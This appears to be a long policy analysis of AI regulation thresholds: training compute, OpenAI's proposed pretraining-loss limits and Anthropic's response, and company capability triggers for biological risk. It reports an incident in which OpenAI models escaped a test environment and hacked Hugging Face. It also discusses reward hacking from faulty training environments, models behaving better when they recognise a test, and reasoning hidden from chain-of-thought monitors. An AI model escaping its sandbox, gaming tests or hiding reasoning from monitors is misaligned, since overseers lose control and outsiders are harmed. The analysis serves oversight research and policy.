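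This gap was probably widest when reasoning models were new. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would have matched it within four to seven months. When a developer uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning, the total reflects that use, and the last operations presumably achieve less than the first ones did.

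### Computation when the model answers

Neither law counts the computation used in inference. Researchers have tried to measure how much of it can substitute for training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) found that, for programs playing the board game Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in computation during play. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, reviewed several techniques. Most could reduce training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more computation per answer. The largest reduction was about a thousandfold, but it required a millionfold more computation per answer and applied only where a computer could easily check which of many attempts was correct.

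Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model that spent longer on each question could beat one 14 times larger, but only on questions that the smaller model could already answer some of the time. On the hardest questions, more training worked better. All these estimates are from before most developers trained their models specifically to use long reasoning, so longer reasoning may now substitute for more training than they suggest.

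Whether it makes sense to train a model with less compute and use more per answer depends on how many answers are needed. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations uses 2 × 10^14 to answer a question. At Jones's rate, a model trained with 10^25 would need fifteen times as many, or 3 × 10^15, to answer it equally well. The developer saves 9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses an extra 2.8 × 10^15 on every answer, so the saving lasts for about 32 billion answers. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would use it up in about a month. A group that wants a million very good answers, for example to find flaws in software, would use less than a ten-thousandth of it.

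A rule on training compute therefore works better for mass-market products than for a few demanding uses, some of which are dangerous. Tools such as a web browser or a coding environment also add capability without any training.

Epoch AI also tracks the best models on a capability index that combines many tests. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The gap reflects both reinforcement learning and longer answers, and it may include other improvements that reached reasoning models first. Still, it suggests that more than half of recent progress at the top has come from methods that a count of training operations captures poorly or not at all.

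### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Most evidence about leading models' compute comes from outside estimates, because developers keep the totals secret from competitors. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and all other later training.

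California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations to single out the most powerful models, but by the end of 2026 some of the world's most capable models were below that level. This is the strongest evidence so far that the threshold excludes models it should cover. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its larger models, but California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so its models below the threshold are exempt.

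In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (note by Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Later models may well have been bigger, but nearly two years later most of them had not reached 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

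McCandlish gave no total for any single model. "Most" means that Anthropic's largest and strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. If Anthropic trained some of its smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, part of the apparent saving comes from distillation, and those models' own totals understate the compute needed to produce them. McCandlish also expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, so at least some of those below the American threshold must be above the European one.

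backslashN worries about the effect on proposed international agreements, many of which would have inspectors watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. At the speeds Meta reported, 10^26 operations take about 32,000 H100 chips running for three months, while 10^25 take about 3,200. Clusters of the smaller size are more common and easier to hide. Nesov replied that this matters only if the most dangerous abilities also appear at the lower level, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

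McCandlish also argued that a threshold of 10^26 had kept the year's best-known AI incident outside regulation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) confirms that the law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

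It is less clear that the compute threshold was the reason. McCandlish's claim implies that the OpenAI models used fewer than 10^26 operations, but he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. SB 53 also has a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report, and it covers loss of control of a model only when this causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injured nobody might have fallen outside the law even if the models had been far above the threshold. Anthropic has nonetheless argued since June for lowering the American threshold to 10^25, which other companies and legislators dispute.

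### Too many models above the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models will cross a given threshold. They projected how much computation the world would use to train AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in earlier years.

| Threshold | Models above it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 | Total by the end of 2028 |
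| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 | Total by the end of 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 | Each year, 2025 to 2028 |

The first two ranges are 90% intervals, and the third gives the median forecasts. The number of new models above either fixed threshold also grows every year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, less than two months before the EU's duties for such models began to apply.

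These forecasts assume that developers will keep putting much of their growing supply of chips into larger training runs. If other companies have become as sparing with training compute as Anthropic, fewer models will pass 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected. Their forecast for 10^25 is probably more likely to hold, since falling prices let more companies afford runs of that size every year.

Many of the models above the threshold will be unremarkable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so a company that trained a model of the same size and capability today would have to meet all of the EU's systemic-risk duties. Dozens of models now outperform GPT-4, including some that are free to download and fall below the threshold.

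In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that a threshold of 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. About a year later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that the higher threshold would have left out most of the year's Claude models, including some that were among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues had anticipated something like this, and wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

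No single threshold solves both problems, because DeepSeek-R1 is stronger than Llama 3.1 405B but used far less compute. Any threshold low enough to cover R1 also covers the Llama model.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept nearly all of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote the fullest defence in 2024, in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. (Heim later worked on the study for the Joint Research Centre.) They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that regulators should use it only to select models for closer scrutiny, and should base safety requirements on tests of the models themselves.

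They argue that compute serves that purpose better than any alternative. It rises roughly with capability, and developers can estimate it before training. Outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares universities and small companies.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. The two sides disagree more about the purpose of a threshold than about the facts. Hooker's evidence weakens the case for a threshold that is supposed to identify dangerous models, but it matters less if crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry and few dangerous models stay below it.

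Developers usually know their total training compute in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before its final pretraining run begins, a company can be sure it will cross the threshold, because it has already committed the chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because a developer can extend it for as long as the model keeps improving. A company might start with a plan for 8 × 10^24 operations and, months later, cross 10^25.

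Training compute is harder to verify than the defence suggests. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could check every developer without new laws or international agreements. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This could expose a company that hides part of its training, but it would also cast suspicion on a company with better algorithms. Nesov, who estimates such figures carefully, had put an earlier series of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure he was considering a quarter of that. A regulator relying on similar estimates might have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting.

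The argument that compute is the best available filter still holds after the disclosure, but it supports a low threshold. Doctors who screen for a disease prefer a test that raises some false alarms to one that misses patients, because a second test can correct a false alarm, but missed patients don't get one. A model that the filter misses doesn't get a second test either. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably still catches nearly all the leading American models, though it missed DeepSeek-R1. The American thresholds of 10^26 are now too high to work as filters, even if they were reasonable when legislators chose them.

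A low threshold is practical only if examining each model that crosses it takes little time and money. Suppose that 200 models, about the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, cross it by the end of 2028, and that two officials need two weeks to examine each one. That is about 17 person-years of work, which a handful of staff could manage. If each crossing instead costs a company $10 million in tests, paperwork and legal advice, the total is $2 billion.

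The two laws in force differ somewhat from the design that Heim and Koessler defend. In the EU, a model above the threshold is subject to the full set of duties unless the company rebuts the presumption, so the threshold largely settles what they would leave to a closer look, although the Commission can also designate models below it. California's threshold triggers lighter duties, but SB 53 gives no official the power to add a model that falls below it. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

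## Proposed limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers refine it. Developers would promise not to cross the limit until they had better ways to monitor what their models do. Anthropic replied in December with figures and objections. Nobody has adopted the limit, so critics have had an unusual chance to examine a threshold before anyone uses it.

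### What loss measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), a tester computes the loss by looking up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, taking the negative natural logarithm, and averaging the results:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

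Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3. The fourth token, with a probability of only 0.1, contributes about 70% of the loss.

Loss registers many improvements that a compute count misses. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the operations, its compute falls by two thirds but its loss stays the same, because the finished model predicts text as well as before. If the developer spends the saving on a better model, the loss falls. A limit on loss therefore does not drift as pretraining becomes more efficient. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,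 considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone for this reason. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

The cost is that a developer knows the loss for certain only after pretraining, although it can forecast the figure from smaller runs.

Loss also differs from accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.59. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but its one confident mistake raises its loss to 0.70.

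### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program can store a token in fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability. Pachocki therefore considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI.

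OpenAI published the previously secret losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. It measured them on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began producing new mathematics at about 0.76. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99. For a loss of 0.76, the probability would be 47%.

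Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where the equivalent probability is about one half. The essay calls for developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

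The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the proposed limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Pachocki also concedes that he does not know which capabilities will appear in the window, and that developers may not be testing for them today. This is a substantial concession, because developers who reach a limit on loss would know that something new may be coming but not what to protect against. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values.

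There may be little time to settle the details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would enter the window about two and a half months later and reach the bottom after four months. At the old pace, entering it would have taken about a year and a half. The faster pace rests on only a few models, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend may be a measurement artefact.

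On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", and would tie the first limit to people's ability to keep monitoring how models behave.

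The essay does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not. Loss also has no obvious human equivalent. It can rank OpenAI's models from weaker to stronger, but it cannot show how far any of them exceeds people, so a limit relative to human ability would also need another measure.

### What reinforcement learning changes

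Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduced the data from Kaplan's post. The table lists four of the OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index and on the public index from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

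| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical loss but score about 15 points apart on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly stronger. Anthropic had a stake in the argument and calculated the index itself, but Epoch AI's public scores put the four models in the same order. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

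These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. Loss was a better proxy for the Claude models of 2026, according to figures reported by 机器之心. The three internal models in the table are unreleased, and Anthropic measures loss on its own scale.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
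| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order, by 1.6 points. Loss therefore seems to work reasonably well as a proxy within one company while that company is improving pretraining and reinforcement learning together. But a limit on loss would stop improvements in pretraining and leave companies free to improve reinforcement learning, the situation in which loss worked worst.

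Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total. If leading closed models behaved the same way, progress under a cap would continue at about 52% of its former speed, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most that a cap could achieve, and doubts that the trend would hold once companies could improve their models only through later training and longer answers. As Ivanov says, halving the speed could still be worthwhile. It would give more time for work on monitoring, but developers could not assume that a model within the limit was no more dangerous than last year's.

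The relation between loss and capability may also be changing. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the improvement in OpenAI's scores on the capability index accelerated much less in 2026 than the fall in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers later offered a hypothesis to explain this gap, that models differ in how well they use additional output. If a given fall in loss now brings less capability than it once did, a limit extrapolated from older models would be too strict.

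### How a company could raise its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Under a cap, a company benefits from making its model look like a worse predictor than it is. A developer could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary, train the model to give it a probability of 10% everywhere, and set the software never to choose it. Every other probability would shrink by a tenth, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. At OpenAI's recent pace, this would hide eight months of progress, and users would notice no difference.

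An auditor who looked at the probabilities would catch that trick. Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, are subtler. A developer could change how quickly the model's adjustments shrink at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective that competes with prediction. It could switch to text diffusion, which does not generate text one token at a time, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training text. None of these choices would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. A company might also make any of them for ordinary technical reasons, without intending to cheat.

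Kaplan argues that deliberately scoring worse is harder on a capability index than on pretraining loss, because customers pay for capability, not low loss. To lower its index score, a company must sell a worse product or misreport its results. The argument is weaker for a company that keeps its best model for internal use, since it has no customers to lose, although its own researchers would still want the model to work well.

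Davidmanheim thinks that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily do worse on a given dataset on purpose. Both views are reasonable. A company that wants to look good can lower its loss on unseen text only by predicting better, so loss is fairly trustworthy when companies publish it to show progress. A limit on how low loss may go gives them a reason to raise their measured loss instead, which is much easier.

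### Where a limit would push developers

The third objection is about safety. If companies cannot improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to take a smaller, cheaper base model and apply very heavy reinforcement learning to it. Companies could take this substitution further by moving some ordinary text prediction into the later stage, after the official measurement. Measuring the finished model instead would not help much, because reinforcement learning changes how a model writes and often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

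Kaplan thinks this route could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a task rewards the wrong thing by mistake, heavy training on it can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of what its developers wanted. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour by models to faulty environments.

Anthropic also released misbehaviour scores from automated tests of four models that had gone through the later stages of training as one batch. Lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would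 elsewhere, so the trend could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk, that a better pretrained model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower loss can consistently do more work without written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then see less of the model's thinking. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found this pattern, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. But he argues the models used as monitors will also improve with better pretraining.

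This evidence supports a narrower use of loss than the one in OpenAI's essays. Loss leaves out much of the progress in general capability since 2024, but it may be a considerably better proxy for how much a model can do out of a monitor's sight, which is also the target that best fits Pachocki's milestone. However, a company could measure that target more directly by giving models difficult tasks and forbidding them to write out their reasoning. draganover asks all the leading companies to publish such results alongside their loss, as OpenAI has done. Some changes to a model's design may also increase its unwritten reasoning more than one would predict from its loss.

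### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures are not comparable, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code and different companies divide text into tokens differently. Claude 1, which Anthropic released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. A direct comparison with OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would wrongly suggest that Claude 1 had passed that window more than three years before OpenAI came near it.

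The software that divides the text is called a tokenizer. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, and that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 600 for each. (The unit is the nat, which is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.) One model's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 330:

600 / 250 = 2.40 nats per token

600 / 330 ≈ 1.82 nats per token.

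Under a rule that forbids a loss below 2.0, the second company breaks the limit and the first is well above it, although their models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would reach a naive limit sooner. Either company could also raise its loss by adopting a tokenizer with longer tokens.

A change of tokenizer can also distort comparisons within one company. thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the published figures for the change. If the new tokenizer divided OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 under the old one, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

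The usual correction is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change, such as the text's length in bytes. If the passage above is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 0.60 nats per byte. After Davidmanheim and others raised the problem, several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not proposed a specific formula and that an adjustment would be easy, which is true of the arithmetic.

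Companies would still have to agree on a text for measuring loss. OpenAI cannot give competitors its private codebase, and a model trained heavily on code will do better on code than on novels. Ord raised the second problem about OpenAI's figures, since recent models train more on code than older ones did. Ivanov's results are reassuring. Ivanov measured loss independently of the tokenizer on three collections of text: web pages, code and a miscellaneous set. Models' results on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of collection barely changed the main estimate. Results on individual datasets within the collections did not always correlate as well, so a shared test should mix many kinds of text.

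The text must also be new to every model, because a model that has memorised a passage will predict it almost perfectly. Ivanov used only material published after all the models' training data ended. A regulator would have to replace the text regularly. Because some texts are harder to predict than others, someone would also have to test a few older models on each new text to keep the scale consistent. This is easy with open models, which anyone can download, but companies with closed models would have to keep their old base models and give an outside tester access to them.

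Measuring loss per byte on a secret, regularly replaced text would therefore make honest results broadly comparable and stop a company from training its model to do badly on the test. It would not prevent general methods of raising loss, such as the meaningless token, or account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would also have to be recalculated, because it is measured per token on code that nobody else has.

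### Measuring more than loss

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures alongside it. According to 机器之心, these include a capability index for fully trained models and internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Companies would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. He does not think compute can serve this purpose, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

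Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" could cover most of this, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. They would still have to decide whether a model must cross the limit on one measure or on all of them. If it must cross on all of them, a company can avoid the rule by raising its model's loss, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule by slowing its chips' links. If one measure is enough, raising the loss doesn't help a company whose model is over the limit on the capability index, but an error in any one measure can stop a harmless model.

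Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects to limits on finished models in general. Companies could keep discovering better methods under such a limit, and AI could then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or somebody stole the methods. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies use new models. Kaplan's focus on AI's contribution to research addresses part of this objection, because that contribution could make the discoveries accumulate.

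Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested this kind of delay, and Kaplan supports it. A company would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research, which would leave time for safety tests. The delay would be as easy to check as the 14-day rule if someone can see when training ended. The company would still need some measure to decide which models count as frontier.

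## Capability triggers in company safety frameworks

Training compute and pretraining loss are indirect signs of what a model can do. Several AI companies also try to assess the danger directly. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test new models for it, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has or may have it. More efficient training doesn't make such a capability trigger outdated, and a company can't avoid it by moving work into a stage whose compute isn't counted. But as models have improved, it has become harder to determine whether they have the ability.

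### From a threat to a safeguard

A company usually starts from a threat scenario, such as a science graduate with no laboratory experience who wants to make a known pathogen. It asks experts what stops such people today. If the answer is a lack of practical skill, the company sets its threshold at the ability that would make up for that lack and chooses tests as a proxy for that ability. Someone then judges from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company applies the safeguards it promised.

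The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes three common kinds of assessment. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts think attackers lack. In a threat simulation, people work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the company measures how much more often those with the model succeed.

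Anthropic assessed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, by comparing it with its strongest models. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it ran only automated biology tests on Haiku and judged it well below those models. Because it judged that those models had not crossed the threshold, it concluded that Haiku had not either. If Anthropic has misjudged the strongest models, its conclusion about Haiku loses its support. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at a particular task. Haiku beat two stronger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions.

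The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two triggers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The intended case is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

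OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, puts a model in its "High" category if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The 2023 version also put a model there if it let an expert develop a new threat, but the revision leaves new threats to the "Critical" category above. In Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the test is whether a model gives people with low to medium resources help "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording from earlier that year covered only people with low resources and their ability to cause mass casualties. Expected harm is harder to test than ability, because it also depends on how many people would try.

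OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's higher trigger is a world that had only the best AI of 2023. Unlike the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, these baselines do not change when a rival releases a better model.

None of these triggers contains a number. They are standards in Kaplow's terms, and the company that wants to release the model decides what "significantly help" means after it has the test results.

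### When a test stops ruling anything out

Many tests for dangerous abilities work by ruling the ability out. The tester picks a task that any model with the ability could do, such as answering questions about how to handle viruses. A model that fails the task lacks the ability, but one that passes may still lack it, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 10% chance that its new model has the dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability passes the test. If only 5% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability to

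0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

A few years later, 95% of models without the ability pass too. A pass then raises the probability only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%.

Failing the test would still clear a model, but almost no model fails, so the company learns almost nothing from the test.

Anthropic's biology tests began to lose their ability to rule out dangerous capabilities with Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Perrigo (2025), writing in TIME, called the release the first real test of the company's 2023 pledge not to release certain models without adequate safety measures. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the tests included questions about bioweapons, virology tasks and trials of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon. In one such trial, plans by people who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the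 internet. Whether a score two and a half times as high amounts to significant help is a matter of opinion. Anthropic could not rule out that it did, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes filters against dangerous answers about biology and stronger protection against theft of the model. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

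Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust its own requirements just before it has to meet them.

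The same difficulty arose with a trigger for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". So the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported the release but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". (Mowshowitz, who also posts as thezvi, reviews Anthropic's releases at length.)

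In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the tests, and Anthropic thought it had probably crossed CB-1, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. By September, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" that threshold. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it did the same for earlier models that were about as capable. The precaution that began with Opus 4 has therefore continued for well over a year without anyone establishing that it was needed. Anthropic now applies it even to Haiku 5.5, so the lower trigger no longer separates its strongest new models from its weakest.

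### Judging the higher threshold

To judge models against CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who try to use them for difficult research and on others who grade the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 places that model below the threshold, but states that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic has also placed all of its later models below the threshold.

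| Model | Date | What Anthropic reported about CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | A much less clear judgement than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Some uncertainty; weak new ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Few genuinely new ideas; scientific errors that users without expertise missed |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Useful for reviewing literature and for computation, but a poor judge of what is new |

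Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the old text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapons project to cross the threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have crossed the threshold under the early May wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between Mythos 5 and the threshold is due to the model's capabilities and how much is due to the edit.

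The exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how much the choice of measure matters, because the model was a large advance in time saved but still weak in the feasibility of the results. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses, which fits a threshold about replacing a specialist's judgement.

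Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method will give warning before that happens.

This doubt is worth taking seriously because small gains on each step of a project can produce a large gain on the whole. Suppose a project has ten steps and a team using the model gets each one right with probability p. The team's chance of completing the project is p^10, which is 3% when p is 0.7, 11% when p is 0.8 and 35% when p is 0.9. The first increase of 0.1 in p adds 8 percentage points, and the second adds 24. Graders who compare each model with the previous one could see steady, modest progress until the whole project suddenly becomes practical.

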